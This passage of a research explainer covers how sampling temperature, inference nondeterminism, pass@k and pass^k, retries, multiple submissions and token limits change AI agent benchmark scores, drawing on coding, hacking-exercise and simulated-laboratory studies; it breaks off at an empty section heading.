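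The best temperature for a whole benchmark depends on how much a higher temperature helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Suppose that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers a model's success rate from 100% to 80% on one task and raises it from 0% to 30% on another. Its average rises from 50% to 55%. If a second model has the same results except that it reaches only 10% on the second task, its average falls from 50% to 45%. The same temperature change can therefore raise one model's score and lower another's, even when both models score the same at 0.

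### Why models respond differently

One likely reason is that training leaves some models with sharper probabilities than others. The effect of a given temperature depends on how far apart a model's scores are. If a second model gave "grep", "find" and "cat" scores of 6, 2 and 0, its probabilities at a temperature of 1 would match those of the first model at 0.5. At the same temperature, the second model's choices would therefore be less random than the first's.

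Du and colleagues measured how spread out each model's probabilities were while it answered mathematics and coding problems. Models with more concentrated probabilities tended to do best at higher temperatures. The correlation between spread and best temperature was -0.895 for mathematics and -0.777 for coding. A general Mistral model did best on the mathematics problems at temperatures from 0.3 to 0.7, while a version trained on such problems did about equally well from 0.5 to 1.5.

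These results come from small, older models and a scoring method under which varied answers can raise the score. Du and colleagues scored 128 answers to each question as a group. They took the most common answer to each mathematics problem and counted a coding problem as solved if any answer passed. The best temperatures for a single attempt by an agent are probably lower, but differences in sharpness should still matter.

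Size and training method also affect how readily a model loops. Pipis and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. At low temperature, the version with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, compared with 37% for the version with 32 billion. Another model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of responses, while the larger model it had learned from looped in 4%. The small model would not loop more if it had learned perfectly from the large one. Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to steps it learned badly, which make low temperatures riskier for it.

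Compressing a model can have a similar effect. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) compressed two Qwen3 models to about two bits per parameter. When the temperature rose from 0 to 0.6, the larger model went from looping in 28.8% of responses to 18.0%, ran out of tokens half as often and became more accurate. The smaller model looped in almost every response at both temperatures.

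Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successful and failed answers, also changes how the model responds to temperature. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B correctly answered 31.5% of a set of mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.6, but 12.7% with greedy decoding. On another set, 25 steps of reinforcement learning raised its greedy accuracy from 9.4% to 63.4%. A variant of the training that adjusted only about 40 tokens per step did equally well, and many of its gains came from changing the first few tokens so that the model stopped repeating the question.

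It is less clear whether the temperature used during reinforcement learning matters. A model trained at a temperature of 1 has learned from the kind of text it writes at 1, including how to recover from unlikely tokens. It may therefore do worse at 0, where its text looks different. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and testing it would require training the same model at several temperatures and evaluating each version at all of them.

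DeepSWE-preview, one of the models in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, fits the idea. Its developers trained it from Qwen3-32B for coding and recommend a temperature of 1.0. It scored much better at 1.0 than at 0, while Qwen3-32B did about equally well at 0 and its own recommended 0.6. But the coding training also changed much else about the model, and the two models were tested at different higher temperatures.

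Default top-p and top-k settings also differ between models. Qwen3-32B ran with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 in that study, following its developers' own evaluations, while DeepSWE-preview ran with neither. Such limits can hide the effect of a high temperature, as the arithmetic shows. No one can know how much they explain in a given comparison without varying them separately.

### Why temperature 0 does not give identical runs

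Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, partly because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding loses the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers, so a different order can slightly change its scores.

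Tiny differences in the computed probabilities usually don't change which token is chosen, because one token is clearly ahead. But when two are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap them. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). On 30 AIME problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, which fell to zero with more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

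The same machine can give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to batching, rather than to rounding alone. A server processes requests from many users together, and software often adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so another user's request can slightly change the scores the model computes for yours.

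Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and evaluators who use a company's hosted model usually can't choose to run it.

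For an agent, a small difference in wording can lead to a different command, result and next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured where pairs of runs on the same task first diverged. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler of two scaffolds, the median was token 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at 0.6 and token 32 at 0. Lowering the temperature to 0 delayed the split, but both medians were still very early in trajectories that usually run to thousands of tokens.

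In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a Python web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. From token 94, the model planned to "search for the Paginator class" in the first run and to "check the Django source code" in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

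Scores at temperature 0 therefore still vary between reruns, and in this study they varied at least as much as at the recommended temperatures. For Qwen3-32B in the simpler scaffold, the standard deviation was 0.7 percentage points at temperature 0.6 and 1.2 points at temperature 0. Evaluators would therefore still need repeated attempts at temperature 0.

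## How much temperature changes scores, model by model

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also has some of the best evidence on how much temperature changes an agent's score. A team at KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran three models on the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They tested each model in two scaffolds, using temperature 0 and the temperature recommended by the model's developers in each. Each model attempted every task ten times in each of these four set-ups, for 5,000 attempts per set-up.

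### A coding model that did much worse at temperature 0

One scaffold was nano-agent, a minimal program that the KTH team wrote, so none of the models had been trained with it. The other was R2E-Gym, which has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview.

Lowering the temperature from the recommended 1.0 to 0 cut the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4% to 20.4% in the nano-agent scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the R2E-Gym scaffold. These are relative drops of 35% and 44%. Random variation between runs can't explain the 11-point drop in nano-agent. Its standard error is less than half a point, and the worst run at 1.0 (28.8%) scored higher than the best run at 0 (21.4%).

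The other two models' scores hardly changed. Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral, scored 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at 0 in nano-agent, and 34.9% at 0.2 and 35.4% at 0 in R2E-Gym. Qwen3-32B scored 16.4% at both 0.6 and 0 in nano-agent, and 23.9% at 0.6 and 22.3% at 0 in R2E-Gym. That last gap of 1.6 points is about twice its standard error, which would usually count as significant in a single comparison, but there are four comparisons for these two models, and the chance of at least one false alarm among four is almost 20%.

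Devstral-2's average scores in nano-agent were practically equal at temperatures 0 and 0.2, but scores varied between identical runs. Its ten runs ranged from 60.6% to 66.6% at 0 and from 61.8% to 65.0% at 0.2. An evaluator who ran each temperature once could have found that 0 was almost 5 points better or more than 4 points worse.

The effect of temperature also depended on the scaffold. At 1.0, DeepSWE-preview did 3 points better in the scaffold it had trained with than in nano-agent, but at 0 it did about a point worse. For Devstral-2, the scaffold mattered far more than the temperature. Its score was about 28 points lower in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent at both temperatures. R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per attempt and nano-agent allowed 500, which may partly explain the gap.

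The experiment's main weakness is that it tried only two temperatures per model, and the gap between them varied by model. For Devstral-2, the temperature rose only from 0 to 0.2. In the earlier example with three possible commands, "grep" has a probability of over 99.99% at a temperature of 0.2, so sampling at 0.2 is almost the same as always taking the most likely token. Devstral-2 might respond strongly to a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0, but the experiment didn't test those temperatures.

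The temperatures tested for DeepSWE-preview covered a wide enough range to show a large effect, but they don't show how the score changes between 0 and 1.0. It could rise steadily, jump just above 0 and then stay level, or peak before 1.0 and then fall. An evaluator would need to know which of these is true to choose a temperature.

It's also unclear why DeepSWE-preview did so badly at temperature 0. The KTH team attribute the difference to exploration. They say some randomness helps the model find solutions it would otherwise miss. Or the model may get stuck in loops at 0, as the reasoning models tested by Pipis and colleagues did. Knowing how often the model's attempts ended in repetition would help to separate the two explanations, but the KTH team did not report it.

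### Hacking exercises with one run per setting

Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, tested more temperatures but had far less data. They built CTFTiny, a set of 50 capture-the-flag exercises of mixed difficulty from a larger benchmark, to make it practical to test many settings. Their scaffold, D-CIPHER, has one agent that plans and others that carry out the steps. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0.

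Claude scored about the same at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8 and did best at 1.0, where it solved 38 of the 50 exercises. GPT-4.1's score barely changed with temperature. It solved 21 exercises at 0.6, its best setting, and 20 at 1.0.

They also tried eight values of top-p, from 0.25 to 1.0. A top-p of 0.25 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 25%, so the agent's choices are close to greedy. Claude still solved about 32 to 34 exercises at every top-p from 0.25 to 0.85, and it solved 38 at 1.0, which removes no tokens. GPT-4.1 was stable from 0.75 to 0.9, peaked at 21 exercises and did not drop much at 1.0.

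Shao and colleagues conclude that a high temperature and a high top-p help strong models like Claude to explore. Claude did best at the most random setting in both sweeps, a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0. Those were also the baseline settings, and Claude's baseline score of 38 was the peak of both sweeps and of a third that varied the maximum number of tokens. Shao and colleagues report no repeat runs, so all three peaks may come from one run that happened to go well, in which case the temperature and top-p sweeps are not independent evidence.

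If Claude had a 76% chance of solving each of the 50 exercises, the number it solved in one run would have a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.76 × 0.24), or 3.0 exercises. The gap between two runs is less certain than either score, with a standard error of about 4.5 exercises. Claude's lead at a top-p of 1.0 was about five exercises, barely more than one standard error, so that run would not have needed much luck to produce it.

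This probably overstates the noise, because agents solve some exercises every time and others never. In the KTH experiment, the standard deviation between runs was 42% to 97% of what the same formula predicts. If CTFTiny is similar, the standard error of the gap is about 2 to 4.5 exercises, so a lead of five could be fairly good evidence or hardly any. The narrow range of Claude's scores at lower top-p values suggests that the noise was towards the low end. But the best of several runs tends to be lucky. If temperature made no difference and the standard deviation were 3, the best of six runs would still beat the average by almost four exercises. A few more runs at each setting would probably have shown whether the lead was real.

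One run per setting can still reveal a large effect. If Claude had lost 39% of its score at some temperature, as Model E did on Intercode in the joint test, it would have dropped from 38 exercises to about 23. A drop of about 15 exercises is more than three times the standard error, so the CTFTiny results are good evidence that Claude has no such drop between 0.2 and 1.0. The results don't cover temperatures above 1.0, where most of Model E's loss probably occurred.

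### Changes in behaviour and in safety scores

A change in temperature can alter an agent's behavior without clearly altering its score. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) studies how models spend a limited budget of simulated laboratory experiments. The agent looks for the best of 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters with a hidden value. It has 15 rounds of four measurements, and each reading contains a random error, typically around 7%. A high reading may be due to luck, so the agent has to decide when to measure a candidate again and when to try a new one. The agent's score is the true value of the one candidate it names at the end.

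In the main experiment, which ran at temperature 0, three of the five models used most of their measurements on candidates they had already tested. Karim and Keon reran part of the experiment with these three models at temperature 1.0. The share of repeated measurements fell by 0.3 percentage points for Opus 4.7 (standard error 0.8), 1.0 for DeepSeek V3.1 (0.3) and 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.0). Given these errors, the change for Gemini is clear, but the one for Opus could easily be zero.

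The temperature change roughly doubled the share of Gemini's measurements that went to new candidates, from under 5% to about 10%, but 89.9% were still repeats. Other changes had larger effects. When Karim and Keon gave the three models a list of untried candidates, repeats fell by 18 to 31 percentage points.

None of the three models clearly chose a better or worse candidate at temperature 1.0. The average value of the final choice changed by at most 0.07, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06, on a scale where the best candidate is worth 8.76. A real effect of 0.07 would matter because the differences between strategies were also small. With the same prompt at temperature 0, the models' choices were only 0.16 to 0.20 worse than those of a simple scripted strategy. The test was too small to confirm or rule out an effect of 0.07.

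These agents had no tools, and in each round they received one prompt with the history so far and replied with their next measurements. A high temperature therefore had fewer chances to cause an error than in a long coding task. Karim and Keon also called the models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to the companies hosting the models, and did not report checking that the temperature setting took effect. If a host ignored the setting for Opus 4.7, changing it would also have had no effect. Evaluators can guard against this by sending the same short prompt many times at each temperature and checking that the answers vary more at higher temperatures.

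South Korea's temperature tests in the joint government exercise measured safety instead of ability. The testers changed only the temperature of one model, Model A, and found no significant effect. France also ran a variation, but it changed the tested model and the instructions to the AI grader, so its results don't show the effect of temperature.

Errors by the AI graders could have hidden even a moderate effect. If a grader gets about a quarter of attempts wrong, a real change of 10 points in the pass rate will appear as a change of only about 5. The pass rate could also hide an effect because UK AISI and its partners counted both refusing a malicious task and safely completing an ordinary one as passes. If a higher temperature made Model A refuse fewer malicious tasks but complete more ordinary tasks safely, the two changes could cancel out.

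### Temperature and reasoning effort in single answers

Collecting single answers takes fewer resources than running agents, so researchers can test more temperatures on more tasks. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models turn written descriptions of mechanical systems, such as a Newton's cradle, into simulation programs. The model first chose the components it needed and then wrote the program, but unlike an agent, it could not run the program and fix mistakes. Software compared each simulation with an expert's version.

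The study tested six models at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. At each temperature, each model attempted 1,000 tasks, made up of 20 random variations of 50 kinds of task. Scores for Google's two Gemma 4 models barely changed with temperature. Ministral-3, a smaller model from Mistral, fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at 1. This 12-point drop is more than five times its standard error if we treat the 1,000 tasks as independent. The other models also did worse at higher temperatures when they did not use reasoning.

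Gerstmayr and colleagues suggest that Gemma 4 was stable partly because of its design, since its developers recommend high temperatures for some tasks. This would fit the earlier finding that models with sharper probabilities tolerate higher temperatures. But Gerstmayr and colleagues do not list top-p or top-k among the settings for each run, so one of these limits on unlikely tokens could also be responsible, as it could for Model F.

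The experiment tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss:20b at low and medium reasoning effort. As the temperature rose, the model's score fell at low effort but improved at medium effort. The best temperature can therefore depend on how much a model reasons, even for the same model and tasks. One likely explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to get stuck in a loop at low temperatures. A temperature chosen at low effort might be wrong for a full evaluation at higher effort.

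This dependence also makes it harder to measure the effect of reasoning. When Gerstmayr and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning, they generally used the default temperature, usually around 1, with reasoning and 0 without. Qwen3.5 scored 76.7% with reasoning and 81.1% without, but either reasoning or the higher temperature may have lowered its score.

A loss like ministral-3's could be smaller for an agent, because it can fix its mistakes, or larger, because it has more chances to make them.

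### Which results repeat

Several evaluations have found that models respond differently to temperature. The clearest cases are Gemma 4 and ministral-3 on the simulation programs, Gemini and Opus in the simulated laboratory, and Models E and F on hacking exercises. The KTH results also suggest this, but they are harder to interpret because the range of temperatures differed for each model. CTFTiny is weak evidence because noise could explain the difference between Claude and GPT-4.1.

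Small effects between temperatures 0 and 1.0 are also common. Scores for GPT-4.1, Gemma 4 and Model A changed little over most or all of this range, as did Claude's between 0.2 and 0.8. Some of these tests could easily have missed a change of several points, so they don't show that temperature has no effect on these models. But they suggest that it is unusual for a score to fall by a third or more within this range.

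The evidence for large effects comes from fewer models. DeepSWE-preview is the only agent here that lost much of its score at temperature 0. This is probably not due to chance, because the result held in two scaffolds and some reasoning models also do worse at low temperatures when they write single answers. Only Model E lost much of its score at a high temperature, but no other experiment in this section went above 1.0, so we don't know how many agents would do the same. Claude's improvement at 1.0 may come from a single run.

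No single temperature seems safe for every model. DeepSWE-preview lost over a third of its score at a temperature of 0, and Model E lost about as much on Intercode at 1.15. The developers' recommended temperature looks like a reasonable place to start, since none of the three KTH models did measurably worse there than at 0. But three models is a small sample, and most of the models tested date from 2025, so the effects could be larger or smaller for newer ones.

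| Model | Tasks | Temperatures | Change as temperature rises | Runs per temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 500 coding tasks | 0 and 1.0 | 20.4% to 31.4% in nano-agent; 19.2% to 34.4% in R2E-Gym | 10 in each scaffold |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 coding tasks | 0 and 0.6 | 16.4% at both in nano-agent; 22.3% to 23.9% in R2E-Gym | 10 in each scaffold |
| Devstral-2 | 500 coding tasks | 0 and 0.2 | 63.8% to 63.5% in nano-agent; 35.4% to 34.9% in R2E-Gym | 10 in each scaffold |
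| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 hacking exercises | Six, from 0 to 1.0 | Stable from 0.2 to 0.8; best at 1.0, with 38 solved | No repeats reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 hacking exercises | Six, from 0 to 1.0 | Nearly flat; best at 0.6, with 21 solved | No repeats reported |
| Opus 4.7 | Simulated laboratory | 0 and 1.0 | Repeated measurements down 0.3 points | Multiple (standard error 0.8 points) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Simulated laboratory | 0 and 1.0 | Repeated measurements down 1.0 point | Multiple (standard error 0.3 points) |
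| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simulated laboratory | 0 and 1.0 | Repeated measurements down 5.5 points | Multiple (standard error 1.0 point) |
| Model A | Safety tests on fraud and data leaks | Eleven, from 0 to 1.0 | No significant change in pass rate | 5 |
| Gemma 4, two sizes | Simulation programs, single answers | Twelve, from 0 to 1 | Essentially flat | 20 variations of 50 tasks |
| Ministral-3 | Simulation programs, single answers | Twelve, from 0 to 1 | 54% to 42% | 20 variations of 50 tasks |
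| gpt-oss:20b, medium reasoning effort | Simulation programs, single answers | Twelve, from 0 to 1 | Improved | 20 variations of 50 tasks |

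## What the number of attempts does to a score

The KTH team ran DeepSWE-preview ten times on every coding task, and 34.4% of the attempts in the R2E-Gym scaffold succeeded. If the team had instead counted a task as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeded, the same runs would have given a score of 52.9%.

### Three meanings of "attempts"

Evaluators often repeat a test and average the results. More repeats make the estimate more precise but don't change the expected score. An agent that solves 30% of tasks in one attempt will still average about 30% over a hundred attempts. In the joint government test, the gain in precision levelled off after about five attempts.

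Evaluators can also count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. This measure, pass@k, stays level or rises as k grows. The attempts are separate, so the agent can't learn from earlier failures. A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed, so it stays level or falls as k grows.

In some setups, the agent can also submit several answers within one attempt. A second submission has a different chance of success from a new attempt, because the agent keeps its earlier work and may know that its first answer was wrong.

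Raising the token limit helps only if the old limit was cutting off attempts that would have succeeded, because it gives the agent no fresh start and no information about its answers.

| Number | Effect of raising it on the expected score | What to report with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, averaged | None; the estimate gets more precise | Repeats per task and the standard error |
| k in pass@k | Rises or stays level | k, the number of attempts actually run, and the success rate |
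| k in pass^k | Falls or stays level | The same |
| Submissions per attempt | Rises or stays level if any correct answer counts | The maximum, what the agent learns after each answer, and the score for first answers alone |
| Token limit | Usually rises, then levels off | The limit and the share of attempts that reached it |

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent makes m attempts at a task and c of them succeed. For any k up to m, the estimates for that task are:

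pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

If three of ten attempts succeed, for example, there are 45 ways to pick two of the ten. In 21 of these pairs both attempts fail, and in three both succeed. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 21/45, or 53%, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%.

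Chen, Tworek and colleagues published the pass@k formula in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex. They generated 200 programs for each of 164 short Python problems and estimated pass@k for k up to 100. Generating more than k programs makes the estimate less noisy because the formula averages over every possible group of k programs instead of relying on one group.

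They also warned against the shortcut of estimating pass@k as 1 − (1 − c/m)ᵏ, where c/m is the measured success rate, because the result is too low on average. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task, so its true pass@2 is 51%, and the evaluator runs two attempts. The shortcut gives 0% if both fail, 75% if one succeeds and 100% if both do, for an average of 40.5%. The proper formula gives 0%, 100% and 100% in the same three cases, for an average of 51%.

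### How k can change a ranking

Calculating pass@k from a benchmark's overall success rate is a bigger mistake, because pass@k depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. Suppose model X always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while model Y has a 0.3 probability of solving each task on any given attempt.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, pass@k | 50% | 50% | 50% |
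| Model Y, pass@k | 30% | 51% | 83% |
| Model X, pass^k | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model Y, pass^k | 30% | 9% | 0.2% |

X leads by 20 points with one attempt, the two are about equal with two, and Y leads by 33 points with five. Y is the better choice for someone who can run five attempts and check the results, while X is better for someone who has to rely on each result.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that DeepSWE-preview had a success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all 500 tasks had been equally hard for the agent, the same success rate would have given a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. So some tasks must have been easy for it and others nearly impossible, with many in between.

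The KTH team suggest that better agents are more consistent, but an agent's consistency depends on its scaffold as well as its model. In the nano-agent scaffold, Devstral-2 had a success rate of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. In R2E-Gym at temperature 0, the same model had the experiment's largest gain from retries, rising 24.9 points from 35.4% at pass@1 to about 60% at pass@5.

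That result is also a real example of a comparison that depends on k. In R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 at temperature 0 led DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0 by one point with a single attempt and by about seven points with five. The KTH team recommend reporting the success rate, pass@k and pass^k together, which would reveal such a difference.

A model with a high success rate can still be inconsistent, even on easy questions that need no agent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. The paper also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four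 times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. For the same five models, this estimate averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the models nearly always succeed on most questions and often fail on a few. The exact percentages wouldn't apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong.

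### Why temperature and k go together

A higher temperature makes an agent's attempts more varied. This can lower the success rate of a single attempt and still raise pass@k, so the best temperature for one attempt may not be best for ten.

Chen and colleagues saw this with Codex in 2021. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They explained that higher temperatures give more diverse programs, and only one of them has to work for a problem to count as solved under pass@k. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) describes a consensus among practitioners to use low temperatures for small k and high ones for large k.

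But diversity alone can't explain the pattern. Jeong (2026) explains why in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts include a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This probability rises whenever p does, so the temperature that is best for one attempt at a given task is also best for a hundred. The best temperature for a benchmark can change with k only because some tasks gain from a higher temperature and others lose.

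In one of Jeong's examples, half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 steadily lowers the chance of solving an easy task and raises the chance of solving a hard one.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, one attempt | 60% | 30% |
| Hard tasks, one attempt | 25% | 40% |
| All tasks, pass@1 | 42.5% | 35% |
| All tasks, pass@10 | 97.2% | 98.3% |

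With one attempt, temperature 0 is clearly better. With ten attempts at temperature 0, the agent almost never fails an easy task, so nearly all its failures are on hard ones, where a higher temperature helps. The best temperature in this example is 0 for one or two attempts, about 0.32 for three, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten.

The best temperature can also fall as k grows. In another of Jeong's examples, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of success from 70% to 10% on a fifth of the tasks and raises it from 20% to 80% on the rest. With one attempt, the best temperature is 1, because most tasks become easier. With three, it is about 0.72, because at higher temperatures most of the remaining failures would be on the tasks that become harder. Evaluators therefore can't assume that more attempts require a higher temperature, and need to measure pass@k at each temperature.

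Tasks that need about k attempts matter most when choosing a temperature. Agents nearly always solve much easier tasks within k attempts and nearly always fail much harder ones, whatever the temperature. Orly and colleagues call this the "Goldilocks" effect. Because of it, a temperature chosen for a given k usually still worked well in their tests of single answers when the mix of easy and hard questions changed.

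### Temperature and retries in agents

These results and examples are about single answers or simple mathematics. Mistral AI and All Hands AI (2025) ran the best relevant test on agents. In *Devstral*, they tested Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Verified at four temperatures.

| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 54.6% | 58.8% | 62.0% |
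| 0.4 | 42.4% | 52.2% | 59.6% | 62.2% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% | 60.4% |

At pass@4 the two lower temperatures scored slightly higher, which the developers called counter-intuitive because they expected higher temperatures to do better at larger k. That lead may be noise, since the gap between the best and worst pass@4 is 2.8 points and its standard error could be as high as 3 points. The table does show that temperature mattered much less than k. Three extra attempts added about 16 to 20 points at every temperature.

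A likely reason is that agents produce varied attempts even at low temperatures, as the early splits between the KTH trajectories showed. A short program written in one go has fewer chances to diverge, so a higher temperature may add more useful variety there. Another possible reason is that the effect appears in agents only when k is much larger than four. Codex did best at a temperature of 0.8 when it had 100 attempts, and few evaluators could afford to run an agent 100 times on every task.

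Some evaluators raise the temperature from one retry to the next. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, used this as a simple baseline to test whether complicated coding agents were worth their cost. Each of the 164 Python problems came with a few example tests. If a program failed them, the model wrote a new one, up to five tries in all. The "retry" version kept the temperature at 0, which can still work because a model's output varies a little even at that setting. The "warming" version used 0 for the first try, 0.3 for the next two and 0.5 for the last two, according to the online *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful*.

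The warming baseline was about as accurate as the best of the complicated agents, with no significant difference. Two of those agents cost over 50% more to run than the baseline, and a third cost over 50 times more. The agents' designers had credited planning, debugging and reflection for the high scores, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that these agents also made repeated tries, which might have been enough to explain the scores. They conclude that comparisons of agents must control for cost, because anyone can raise accuracy through "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying".

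It isn't clear that changing the temperature between attempts adds much. Orly and colleagues calculated the best mix of temperatures for each k and compared it with using a single temperature. Any one temperature used for every k did about 10% worse than the best mix at some values of k, but choosing the single temperature to suit each k closed most of that gap. Splitting the attempts evenly between two temperatures leaves only half of them at the right one for any given task. This helps only if an attempt at the right temperature is at least about twice as likely to solve the task as an attempt at a compromise between the two.

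Retries can also make a headline score hard to interpret. For their main results, Devstral-Small's developers allowed up to three attempts per task, the first at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1. They ran all 500 tasks once, 191 a second time and 121 a third time, and generally kept the later solution. The share solved rose from 43.0% to 46.8%. The final score falls between the agent's pass@1 of about 43% and its pass@3 of 55% to 60%, so comparing it with another model's pass@1 would favour Devstral-Small by almost four points.

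### Several submissions in one attempt

Letting an agent submit again within the same attempt can raise its score as much as giving it fresh attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI measured this with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Each agent could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In half the attempts the agent learned whether each answer was right, and in the rest it learned only that its answer had been saved. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

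| Benchmark | Tasks | Gain over the first answer, without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Coding | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically clear difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents kept finding new correct answers for 12 or 13 submissions. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, they made 90% of their gains within three submissions.

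In the runs without feedback, the agent got credit for any correct answer it gave, even if it then replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. A user who sees only the final answer wouldn't get the full gain shown in the table.

Feedback on an attempt is realistic when the agent's user would have that information too. A programmer can run the tests and tell the agent that its code still fails, but a patient asking for medical advice can't tell it whether its answer was correct. McFadyen and colleagues advise evaluators to report how many submissions they allowed and what the agent learned after each one, and to justify both choices by how people will use the agent.

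### Longer attempts

Raising the token limit can also change a score substantially. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests of agents on hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Their success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time the limit doubled. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with a limit between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. The samples were large enough to show this trend, but too small to estimate the success rate precisely at any one limit.

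In the joint government test, Model E gained almost nothing from a higher limit, probably because it often got stuck repeating itself. Devstral-Small solved 36.8% of its coding tasks with a limit of 30 turns and 46.8% with 50, but raising the limit to 100 brought no further gain.

UK AISI's later article *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a hacking task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to still have an 80% chance of completing it. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with a limit of 50 million.

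An evaluator can use a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Averaged over the six models, the ten short attempts did better on every benchmark. The score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench, but by less than three points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath.

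Newer models tended to gain less from splitting a token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models solved more with one long attempt than with ten short ones, though that test had only 12 tasks. On agent tasks, splitting also helps only when the budget is large. On TerminalBench, ten attempts beat one only when the total reached 5 million to 10 million tokens, because below that each short attempt ended before the agent could get far. The number of attempts and the token limit therefore need to be chosen together, as do temperature and k.

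### Luck and rule-breaking

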